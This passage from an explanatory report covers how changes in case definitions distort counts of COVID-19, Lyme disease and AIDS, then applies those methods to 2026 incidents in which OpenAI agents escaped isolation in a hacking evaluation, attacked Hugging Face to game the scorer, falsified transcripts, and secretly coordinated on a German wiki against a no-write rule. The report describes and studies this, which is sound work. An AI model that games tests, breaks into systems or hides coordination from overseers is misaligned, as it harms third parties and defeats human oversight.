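| 1 | 15 January | Required a link to Wuhan, four signs of viral pneumonia and whole-genome sequencing of the virus |
| 2 | 18 January | Accepted a PCR test; no longer required that antibiotics had failed |
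| 3 | 22 January | Changed only the grading of severity |
| 4 | 27 January | Accepted links to other affected areas; required two kinds of clinical sign instead of three |
| 5 | 4 February | In Hubei province only, counted patients with pneumonia on a scan and no virus test |
| 6 | 18 February | Removed the exception for Hubei |
| 7 | 3 March | Accepted an antibody test |

The outbreak began in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. Hubei started using the exception eight days after the Commission allowed it, and the news site Sixth Tone could find no clear reason for the delay. For 12 February, Hubei reported 14,840 new cases, of which 13,332 were clinically diagnosed, according to Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19 after diagnosis criteria* (2020). Without the clinically diagnosed cases, the figure would have been 1,508. Provincial officials said they made the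 change so that these patients would promptly receive the standard treatment for confirmed cases. Hubei had tied treatment to the surveillance category, which CDC tells American doctors not to do.

WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) left the clinically diagnosed patients out of that day's total "for consistency" and listed only the 1,820 new laboratory-confirmed cases in all of China. WHO also asked China when the other cases had occurred and whether they had previously been suspect cases. Its emergencies director, Mike Ryan, told reporters that some of them went back days or even weeks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sharp Overnight Increase In Chinese COVID-19 Cases; Heightened Concerns About Pandemic*. The jump was therefore a poor measure of how many people had fallen ill on 12 February.

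A day later, Hubei removed 1,043 cases after checking them, along with 108 deaths that it had counted twice (National Health Commission, *Feb 14*, 2020). By then, WHO (2020) listed laboratory-confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases in separate columns. Its running total of 15,384 clinically diagnosed cases is exactly the number that would remain if all 1,043 removed cases had come from that group.

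The earlier changes caused no such spectacle, but they may have distorted the picture more. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, tried to estimate what each one did to the count of laboratory-confirmed cases. They assumed that infections grew exponentially until the lockdowns of 23 January and that each new definition raised the share of infections counted. In simplified form, before the lockdowns:

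cases counted with onset on day *t* = *p* × *I*₀ × e^(*rt*)

Here *I*₀ is the daily number of infections at the start, *r* is the growth rate per day, and *p* is the share of infections that the current definition counts. Cases grow at the same rate as infections if *p* stays constant, and faster if *p* is rising.

Tsang and colleagues dated cases by when patients fell ill, which was typically more than a week before they were counted. A new definition could therefore also add people who had fallen ill before it took effect, and the researchers allowed for this over the ten days before each change. They fitted separate models for Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of mainland China, but assumed that each definition had the same effect in all three.

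They estimated that the share of infections counted rose by a factor of 7.1 from version 1 to version 2, 2.8 from version 2 to version 4, and 4.2 from version 4 to version 5, for a combined factor of about 80. The 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true values under the model, are wide. For the 7.1-fold increase, the interval runs from 4.8 to 10.9.

The changes made the early epidemic look much faster than it probably was.

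| Doubling time before 23 January | Ignoring the changes | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 4.5 days | 8.7 days |
| Rest of Hubei | 3.9 days | 7.0 days |
| Rest of mainland China | 3.6 days | 7.0 days |

In Wuhan, the unadjusted growth rate was 0.15 per day and the adjusted rate was 0.08, so nearly half of the apparent growth came from officials counting a rising share of infections. The unadjusted rates imply that each patient infected about three other people, compared with about two under the adjusted rates.

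Tsang and colleagues then estimated that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (credible interval 161,000 to 359,000) if version 5 had applied from the start and laboratories had had enough tests. China had reported 55,508. Allowing earlier patients 15 days instead of ten to enter the count raised the estimate to 253,000.

The condition about enough tests is important because laboratories were expanding their capacity during the same weeks, and the model has no separate term for that. If testing increased around the date of a new definition, the estimated effect of the definition would include the extra cases. This may help explain the factor of 4.2 for version 5, whose best-known change concerned patients without a laboratory test. Tsang and colleagues note that diagnosing patients from scans freed tests for other people. The estimates are best read as the joint effect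 of wider criteria and more testing.

*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* corrects only for Hubei's February surge, on the grounds that the other changes to the case definition were minor and did not coincide with sudden jumps. But when an epidemic is already growing quickly, a change that adds patients from the previous ten days can look like slightly faster growth rather than a sudden jump. According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, earlier models usually stopped before 13 February to avoid the problem, so they could not cover what happened afterwards.

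In June 2022, CSTE changed the US definition of a probable COVID-19 case so that having symptoms and contact with a known case was no longer enough to qualify. CDC explains that investigating every case and tracing contacts no longer contained the virus, so counting these cases was no longer necessary.

### Lyme disease in the United States, 2022

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection from ticks that often begins with a spreading rash. Laboratories diagnose it mainly by testing blood for antibodies. Until 2022, a case usually needed both clinical information and a positive test, so health departments had to contact doctors about the test results they received. This became too much work in the worst-affected states, so New York, Massachusetts and others adopted their own shortcuts, but CDC often could not accept the resulting cases.

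Since 1 January 2022, high-incidence states have counted Lyme disease cases on laboratory evidence alone. A state is high-incidence if it has averaged at least ten confirmed cases per 100,000 people over three consecutive years. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia qualified at the time. Everywhere else, a case still needs clinical signs to be counted.

The tiers now mean different things in states above and below this threshold. Under the definition CDC published, a person with a positive standard antibody test and no clinical information is a probable case in New York and a suspect case in Ohio. High-incidence states have no confirmed tier. A state that reaches the threshold must switch permanently to the high-incidence rules, so further breaks will appear in individual states' figures in different years.

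Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (2024), compared 2022 with the average for 2017 to 2019. They skipped 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted reporting.

| | Average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +69% |
| High-incidence jurisdictions | 34,557 | 59,734 | +73% |
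| Low-incidence jurisdictions | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | 35 times as many |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | −19% |

Massachusetts and New York together account for 68% of the national increase. Tick bites are very unlikely to have become 35 times as common in Massachusetts. Kugeler and colleagues concluded that the rise probably reflected the change in surveillance rather than a change in infection risk.

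The new rules changed both halves of the formula. They raise Se by counting many true cases that health departments had previously dropped because no doctor sent the clinical details. They also count more look-alikes, because antibodies can persist for months or years after treatment. Someone who had Lyme disease in 2020 and a different illness in 2022 could test positive and enter the 2022 count. The rate rose by 12% among children aged five to nine and more than doubled among people aged 75 to 79. Old infections may explain part of that difference, but doctors may also test older patients more often, and older patients may have more advanced disease.

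The new rules also miss some cases. Patients with an early rash often have no detectable antibodies yet, and high-incidence states no longer count patients without a positive test. This could be one reason Pennsylvania's figure fell, if its doctors had been reporting many such rashes.

*From Tick to Test*, a review of tick-borne disease surveillance, describes a study done before the change, in which laboratory-only counting in high-incidence states produced on average 1.2 times as many cases as CDC's published figures. The actual ratio in 2022 was about 1.7. CDC's forecast for AIDS had also been too low, so a projection made before a change is a poor substitute for measuring its effect afterwards.

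Figures from two large medical practices in Massachusetts show how much the choice of criterion matters. *Electronic Health Record Data for Lyme Disease Surveillance, Massachusetts, USA, 2017–2018* gives the sensitivity and predictive value of several criteria, checked against a review of patients' full records. Dividing the true cases counted by the predictive value gives the total count. For every 100 true cases, the results would be roughly as follows:

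| Criterion | True cases counted | Look-alikes counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | 87 | 77 | 164 |
| Antibody screening test | 57 | 41 | 98 |
| Diagnosis code with antibiotics within 14 days, or a positive Western blot (a more specific antibody test) | 100 | 22 | 122 |

The screening test gives the most accurate total, 98 for 100 true cases, even though it finds the fewest of them. The look-alikes it counts by mistake happen to offset nearly all the true cases it misses. That balance would change if look-alikes became more or less common, so an accurate total one year may be wrong the next.

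### Grading the same reports twice

The most direct way to measure the effect of a new definition is double classification, in which officials classify the same reports under both definitions for a time. Both counts then come from the same T and L, so only Se and Sp can explain the difference. Dividing the new count by the old gives a factor for converting counts from earlier years.

Classifying cases under both the old and new definitions works only if people keep collecting the evidence the old one needs. The AIDS reports of 1993 were partly classified both ways, since CDC knew which of them met the older criteria. The classification was incomplete because a low CD4 count was enough under the new definition, and few people had a reason to record anything more. To complete it, doctors and officials would have had to keep reporting illnesses that no longer affected whether the patient counted.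 For Lyme disease, CSTE wanted to end that kind of extra work.

A factor calculated from a short overlap can also be wrong. Reported AIDS cases were 178% higher in the first quarter of 1993 than a year earlier, but in the last quarter the increase was 67%. A factor calculated from the first quarter would have included the backlog of people who had been ill for years. A single national factor also doesn't suit every state, because the added criteria accounted for 35% of cases in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado.

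### Regrading old records

Analysts can apply a new definition to old cases if the evidence still exists, as Taiwan did with stored SARS samples. Nova Scotia, a Canadian province where Lyme disease is common, began confirming cases by laboratory results alone in January 2023. *Changing case definition* (Nsitem, Cram and colleagues, 2026) applied the new definition to the province's stored laboratory results for 2018 to 2022. This gave 4,238 confirmed cases for those years, compared with 1,745 under the old definition.

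Rates also rose clearly under the new definition, but went up and down with no clear direction under the old one. The gap between the two rates was narrowest in 2019 and widened sharply from 2020 to 2022. Nsitem and colleagues link this to the pandemic, when public health staff had less time to follow up positive tests and collect the clinical information needed to confirm a case. The old definition therefore became less sensitive in practice, although its wording had not changed.

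A single conversion factor would have hidden this. The new definition counts about 2.4 times as many cases over the five years, so multiplying each old figure by 2.4 would give the right total, but the trend would be no clearer than before.

Cases can be regraded under a different definition only if someone recorded the evidence it requires. Nova Scotia could apply a laboratory-only definition to old files because they contained laboratory results. Applying old criteria to new cases is much harder. In the United States, Kugeler and colleagues had a date of first symptoms for 68% of cases from 2017 to 2019 but only 5% in 2022, so nobody could apply the old Lyme criteria to most of the new cases. Analysts then have to use a model, as CDC did for AIDS and Tsang and colleagues did for COVID-19, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. People who count rogue AI agents could keep regrading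 possible by storing the raw evidence for every sighting, including those that fit no tier.

### Marking the break

The simplest remedy is to mark the date of the change in the data series and tell readers not to compare figures across it. Kugeler and colleagues did more or less this, stating that the new Lyme figures can't be compared in detail with earlier ones. Later users of the data need the warning too. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses Lyme disease as an indicator of climate change, and its *Technical Documentation* (2024) notes that the agency revised all its charts to align with the 2022 definition and with changes in surveillance over time.

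Marking a break in the counts where the definition changed prevents a false conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the disease has spread. Marked breaks also become useless if they come too often. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* lists changes in 1996, 2008, 2011, 2017 and 2022. China's seven versions of its COVID-19 definition would leave segments only days long.

The break may not have a single date either. Hubei began using the February exception more than a week after the Commission allowed it, and the patients added under it had fallen ill at various earlier times. A line drawn at 4 February, the date of the guideline, would therefore misplace the break in the data.

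### A separate curve for each tier

Publishing a separate curve for each tier lets readers follow a tier whose criteria haven't changed. The separate columns in WHO's reports made this possible in February 2020. New laboratory-confirmed cases in China rose about 10% between WHO's two reports, from 1,820 to 1,998, while Hubei's combined figure made it look as if cases had surged.

However, the number of confirmed cases depends on the supply of tests. Hubei created its extra category because laboratories could not test everyone, and under those conditions a flat confirmed curve may mean only that laboratories were working at full capacity. If a clinically diagnosed patient later tests positive, an agency must also remove that person from the clinically diagnosed count when adding them to the confirmed count, or the combined total will include them twice.

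Separate curves for each tier are misleading when the meaning of a tier changes. A national curve of confirmed Lyme cases would drop sharply in 2022, because the states with nearly all the cases stopped having a confirmed tier. A reader who looked only at confirmed cases would conclude that the disease had almost disappeared in a year when total reported cases rose by 69%.

### Changes in how people search

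None of these remedies corrects for changes in how many reports come in. Nova Scotia's regraded figures use one definition throughout, but the number of Lyme tests in the province rose along with them. A more sensitive test also came into use in April 2021. Nsitem and colleagues accounted for the new test and still found an upward trend, but they could not separate the effect of more testing from that of more disease. Any rise in AI incident counts that follows a burst of publicity could likewise reflect more reporting rather than more incidents.

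By September 2026, CDC was receiving more than 80,000 reported US Lyme cases a year, up from 62,551 in 2022, although the national definition had not changed again. Some of the increase could be real, and some could come from better reporting, since health departments had trouble receiving results from the newer tests in 2022 and standard codes for those tests became available only in early 2023. CDC also tracks insurance claims, emergency department visits for tick bites, and the spread of infected ticks. A revised case definition does not directly change how many people go to an emergency department with a tick bite. But these measures have their own flaws, and CDC warns that its estimate of 476,000 people treated each year, based on insurance claims, may be too high.

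## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on a German wiki: evidence of autonomy

Nova Scotia could regrade its old Lyme cases because the laboratory results were still on file. Two 2026 incidents involving AI agents run by OpenAI also left records good enough to review. In July, hundreds of agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between May and July, other agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers, to share answers to their tasks.

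Outside reviewers read the Hugging Face attackers' logs at OpenAI's offices, but the team that found the wiki activity in August had only the traces on public websites. Team members Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their findings on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July. It reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs and recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to the law firm Steptoe. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, six days after the lockout.

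OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. The timeline in collusion.wiki, which draws partly on OpenAI's report of 26 August, lists a security alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to evaluations, the tests OpenAI runs on its models, and let the run continue. In early July, the server that supplies agents with software packages failed under their load, and OpenAI rebuilt it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board.

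On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

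The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the prescribed way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and much less for the answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, they did all this because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed with what they already had.

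Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity had already dropped considerably when Hugging Face locked out the rest.

Transcripts are the closest equivalent to laboratory evidence in an agent case, but at least 96 of the transcripts here, about 7%, contain actions that agents falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The falsifications the reviewers found were small and obvious, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made errors that the reviewers sometimes took a long time to catch.

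OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions that the review would cover. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford's view that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. His objection matters more for what the review left out, such as earlier incidents in training, than for the basic figures. The reviewers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

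### The messages on DseWiki

DseWiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade. The agents that took it over were working on timed research questions. A typical task had five rounds, with many minutes for the first question and perhaps one minute for each later one. OpenAI allowed the agents to read the internet but not to write to it, and the agents got around this restriction. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so sharing answers gave them a large advantage.

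The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May, posting lists of useful links. A moderator began deleting their pages on 2 June. On 16 June the agents started messaging each other in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

### What each piece of wiki evidence proves

**Self-given names.** The agents used more than 3,700 names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI. A name alone proves almost nothing, because anyone who can edit a wiki can sign as an OpenAI agent. The dates in the names are slightly stronger evidence. The researchers think OpenAI had told each agent a different, randomly chosen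 date, which a prankster would have had no obvious reason to imitate.

**Azure addresses.** Of roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from addresses on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies, so the addresses show only where the machines were. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. These visits are more telling because they tie the activity to OpenAI's models, but a customer using those models could have left the same trace.

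From 21 June, 13 IP addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki, with browsing patterns that looked human. Another 42 addresses showed similar patterns. The first edition of collusion.wiki called the visitors "OpenAI-related", and the later edition calls them employees. The visits show that people at OpenAI knew about the pages. They don't prove that OpenAI ran the agents, because its security staff would also have looked if a customer were misusing its models. The posting stopped a day after the visits began, which is some evidence that OpenAI stopped it, but a test that ended on schedule could have produced the same pattern.

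The posts contained answers, requests for help and ways around restrictions, all for a task that looks like a training or testing exercise. The researchers could not find that task among public ones. A person with a script could have produced the text, but it is hard to see why anyone would fake thousands of edits about topics such as past tobacco use in the United States. The posts do not include the agents' private reasoning, which only OpenAI holds.

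On 19 June, one agent noted that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup copy under a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The page shows that its writer was watching the site and adjusting to events, but not whether the writer was an agent or whose agent it was.

These five items form two largely separate lines of evidence for OpenAI's involvement. The names, the content and the backup pages are all text on the wiki, so one skilled imitator could have faked them together. The network addresses come from server records and public registries, and those registered to OpenAI would have been especially hard for an outsider to fake.

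An OpenAI customer could still have been running the agents. The researchers thought this unlikely because running so many agents for six weeks would be expensive, and the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. This argument by exclusion is sensible, but like the early SARS diagnoses, it depends on having thought of every alternative.

### What OpenAI confirmed and disputed

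Before the report appeared, OpenAI told Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter that it could not respond to findings it had not seen. Two people familiar with the matter told them OpenAI officials had known for weeks. By 7 September OpenAI had confirmed the incident and called it misalignment, a term for an AI system's failure to follow human intentions. It did not say when it had learned of the activity. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not give the date.

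Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said that the agents' efforts to tamper with the website amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI also denied a claim by Reuters' sources that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said that the wiki activity had no connection with Hugging Face.

A developer's confirmation can partly serve the role that a positive culture serves in confirming an infection, because the developer can match a public trace to its own records. But the developer has an interest in the result. OpenAI gained little by admitting that its agents had misbehaved, so the admission is credible. A denial would have been much weaker evidence, especially without access to the logs.

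Requiring such a confirmation would also make the count depend on when companies choose to speak. The wiki episode would have been unconfirmed on the morning of 4 September and confirmed within three days, although the public evidence had barely changed. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), even though volunteers had by then reported likely agent traces on other sites.

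### Did the agents choose their own actions?

The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack contain direct evidence of autonomy. OpenAI instructed each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule extensively and worked hard to get around it. The agent that founded the main message board found a place where it could leave messages, then asked for help about seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible.

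The agents' mistake about the scorer is further evidence that no person was in charge. Anyone at OpenAI who knew how the test worked would have had no reason to order an attack to find out.

The swarm, meaning the whole group of agents that exchanged messages, acted without a person directing it, but the autonomy of individual agents is harder to judge. One coordinating agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. On 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack, most of them quickly. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so many of them may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

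The evidence that the agents on the wiki chose their actions unprompted is indirect, because the researchers saw neither the agents' instructions nor their reasoning. The ban on writing to the internet suggests that nobody told the agents to post. The backup page is the best single piece of evidence, since the moderator's deletions had nothing to do with the research task and the agent had to work out a response. Readers can't tell from a public post whether a person prompted it, but OpenAI's description of the episode as misalignment largely removes that doubt.

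In both incidents, the agents chose how to pursue the goal of scoring well, but the goal itself came from OpenAI. Both therefore count as autonomy under a definition based on actions, but not under one that requires an agent to set its own goals.

### Did anything show self-funding or persistence?

The published evidence does not show any agent funding itself, which would include running on stolen computing power. The closest case was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents took over a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents ran code there and on Hugging Face's servers, but the AI models that decided what to do next ran on computing power provided by OpenAI.

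For the wiki case, collusion.wiki lists agents' use of addresses at the cloud companies AWS and DigitalOcean, and says that some agents seem to have obtained disposable email accounts. An address does not show who paid for the machine behind it. Investigators would need billing records to treat the addresses as evidence of self-funding.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, describes a clearer case in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. An agent would move to hardware outside its developer's control and either pay for it or use it without the paying customer noticing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replies that the best current models need huge data centres and that few places could host them.

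The backup pages are evidence that messages persisted, but an agent shows persistence only if it keeps running. The moderator was deleting text, and saving a second copy did not keep the agent that wrote it running. The agents did prepare for being shut down. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* mentions posts about preserving information in case OpenAI terminated individual agents, and the researchers found regular signals that agents had set up to discover when this would happen. However, these preparations apparently kept no agent running when the activity ended on 22 June.

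Saved messages can let a project continue without the agent that started it. At Hugging Face, the agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. But OpenAI had launched the newer agent, and if it had launched no more agents, none would have read the notes.

OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the package server on 6 July, but two days later newly launched agents were leaving messages again. The founder of the main board did not know about the earlier ones. This looks more like a second infection from the same source than a relapse, because the behaviour returned although no agent is known to have survived. The edits to DseWiki on 1 and 2 July are more ambiguous, because the posts alone are not enough to tell whether they came from agents that were still running or from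 new ones.

Some of the last agents at Hugging Face even offer evidence against persistence. When their access stopped working on 13 July, one took the failure to mean that the server was busy and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that the stolen credential was no longer valid.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Researchers who call the agents rogue point to conduct that OpenAI did not intend. Von Arx told Reuters it was extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted its agents to coordinate or to write on the open internet. OpenAI concedes much of this by using the word "misalignment". The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack are stronger evidence, because agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and then joined it.

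The wiki incident also weakens the argument that agents hacked only because OpenAI had set them a hacking test, because the wiki agents had ordinary, harmless search tasks, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, considers the wiki incident less severe than the Hugging Face one but still worrying (*Import AI 472*, 2026).

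Critics say calling a program "rogue" treats it as a person and draws attention away from the people responsible. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. In his view, they communicated because training rewarded it, and the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, regards the Hugging Face attack as negligence rather than the work of a highly capable AI that had gone rogue. He sits on the Frontier Risk Council, an OpenAI advisory body.

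Misra's explanation is plausible but untested. The remark about training agents to collaborate supports it, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Even if he is right, training can reward behaviour that the developer's instructions forbid, so the agents may have acted as trained and still against OpenAI's intentions. Guerrero-Saade's point about negligence is also compatible with counting the incidents as cases, just as patients in a hospital outbreak count as cases even if poor hygiene explains it.

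The two sides are mostly arguing about causes and blame. Whether an agent is rogue in the stricter sense depends on whether an operator directs it or can stop it, and on that question the evidence favours the critics. Both groups of agents ran on OpenAI's resources, so what they did, however serious, was unauthorised agent activity. OpenAI could presumably have ended the Hugging Face attack at any time.

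But OpenAI did not discover the attack while it was happening. The ability to shut down an agent offers little protection if the operator does not know there is anything to shut down. A definition that relies on "able to stop" should specify whether the operator must also be aware of the agent. If awareness is required, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came much closer to being rogue for several days in July.

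### One incident or 18,000 posts?

The figures below all describe the same two events, counted in different units.

| Unit | Hugging Face attack | DseWiki episode |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Swarms | 1 | 1 |
| Agents or names | about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of them in the attack | more than 3,700 names |
| Messages | more than 70,000, including files | about 18,000 posts, some on other wikis |
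| Actions or raw entries | about 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's logs; 1.2 million entries on the message board | about 17,000 edits |

Which incident looks larger depends on the unit counted. The Hugging Face attack involved about four times as many messages as the wiki episode, but the wiki episode involved about three times as many names as the attack did agents. The reviewers could count the Hugging Face agents through their transcripts. Names on the wiki are a poor substitute for that count, because one agent could use several names and two agents could pick the same one. Raw entries are an even worse measure of size, since the agents split files into pieces and 5,855 files filled more than a million entries.

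It is debatable whether the agents formed one swarm or two. Researchers treat the two groups as separate, partly because OpenAI had given the wiki agents web access, while the Hugging Face attackers had to break out of a sandbox to get web access (Fortune (2026)). Mowshowitz sees a connection because messages on the Hugging Face attackers' board began with "zz", a prefix he traces to the wiki. The shared prefix could mean that one group learned from the other, or that similar models in the two groups started using it independently.

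Three entries in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, show how easily such an episode can be split or merged with another. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the same events in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines them with the attack on Hugging Face. Counting the entries would give three incidents instead of two, and sorting them by stated date would put one 2026 episode in two earlier years.

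The unit also affects the trend. Suppose a third incident involved ten agents. A count of incidents would rise from two to three, or by 50%. A count that added the wiki names to the agents on the Hugging Face board would rise from about 4,900 to 4,910, or by 0.2%. Small incidents would barely change the second count, and one very large swarm could dominate it for years.

OpenAI's confirmation establishes that its agents were behind the wiki episode, but not that they wrote every post. About 250 of the edits came from outside Azure, and roughly half of the names did not point to OpenAI. An analyst could list the episode as one incident with strong evidence, but listing the 18,000 posts as separate cases would require grading each one on its own evidence. For many posts, there is little evidence beyond their presence on the same wiki.

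## Volunteer searches for agent traces: linking a sighting to a known swarm

When collusion.wiki published its findings on 4 September 2026, it also released the agents' posts for anyone to download. Axios reports that within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the rest of the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that coordinates on Discord. Other people searched alone or on behalf of companies and nonprofits, and within a week several of them had reached different totals.

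### What the tallies count

In the Reuters article *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared six sets of findings. One came from CivAI, a California nonprofit, and another from the Nightingale collective, the team behind collusion.wiki.

| Searcher | Date of tally | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivAI | 9 September | Previously undisclosed sites, used from May to July | 18 |
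| Nightingale | 9 September | Previously unreported sites with credible finds | 23 |
| Kenneth DeGraff, software developer | 9 September | Sites where agents left information | at least 10 |
| Swarmchasers | 10 September | Sites with likely agent activity | at least 14 |

Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the number of sites above ten. Most lists included the same wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners from two universities. Nightingale had counted 23 sites but had added only ten of them to its report by 10 September.

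The amount of agent activity also varies widely from site to site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a high school chemistry wiki with close to 30 agent edits, while DseWiki had about 17,000. Most of the new finds consisted of a handful of posts, so they multiplied the number of known sites but added few known messages.

### Matching names, phrases and link formats

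Volunteers looked for three main kinds of match with the German wiki: identical strings of text posted elsewhere around the same time, identical or similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa. A long string is unlikely to appear twice by chance. A shared question is weaker evidence, because two companies could test their agents on the same public statistics.

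Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes roughly 1,000 further messages that agents had stored in web addresses instead of on wiki pages. Most shared destinations and identifiers with the wiki posts, and their labels had a similar format, often a word followed by a number. No label appeared in both sets, which Zenity expected because the agents labelled individual messages and had no accounts.

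Of the 1,000 messages, roughly 600 have a direct match to the swarm. About a third concern subjects absent from the original report, such as a private school in Srinagar and a South African cycle race, and resemble the swarm's work mainly in method. The remaining few dozen are bare tests with no usable link.

### How far the epidemiological comparison holds

Like an epidemiological link, a fingerprint match makes it more likely that a sighting is real before anyone has conclusive evidence. It can also connect the sighting to a confirmed case, since OpenAI had confirmed the wiki incident. But Zenity also searched from addresses it only suspected the agents had used, and from its own new finds. Those links may connect a sighting only to another suspected case, as links could under WHO's early SARS criteria.

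An epidemiological link is an exposure that could have passed on the infection, such as nursing a patient, whereas a fingerprint match is a similarity between two texts. The match is more like finding the same strain of a bacterium in two patients. Two posts may match because one swarm wrote both, because separate groups of agents ran on the same model with similar instructions, or because a person read one post and copied it, which cannot happen with a bacterial strain.

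The value of a match depends on how rare the fingerprint is outside the swarm:

odds after the match = odds before × (share of swarm posts with the fingerprint ÷ share of other posts with it)

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 posts under review comes from the swarm, and that a certain name pattern appears in half of the swarm's posts and one in 10,000 other posts. A post with the pattern then has a 98% chance of coming from the swarm. If people start copying the pattern, so that it appears in one in 100 other posts, the chance falls to about 34%. Publishing such a pattern helps searchers find more traces, but it also makes each later match weaker evidence, because people can copy the pattern.

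Recorded dates can rule out some forgeries. If a server or search index recorded a post before 4 September, someone who learned the pattern from the report cannot have forged it. Zenity's messages, for instance, had all entered search indexes by 20 July. A date written in the post itself doesn't help, because a forger can write any date.

### Copying after publication

The early articles by Satter and Seetharaman, by Nolan, and by Axios don't mention anyone imitating the swarm, but all three appeared within a week of the report. Agents did the clearest documented copying after the report was published.

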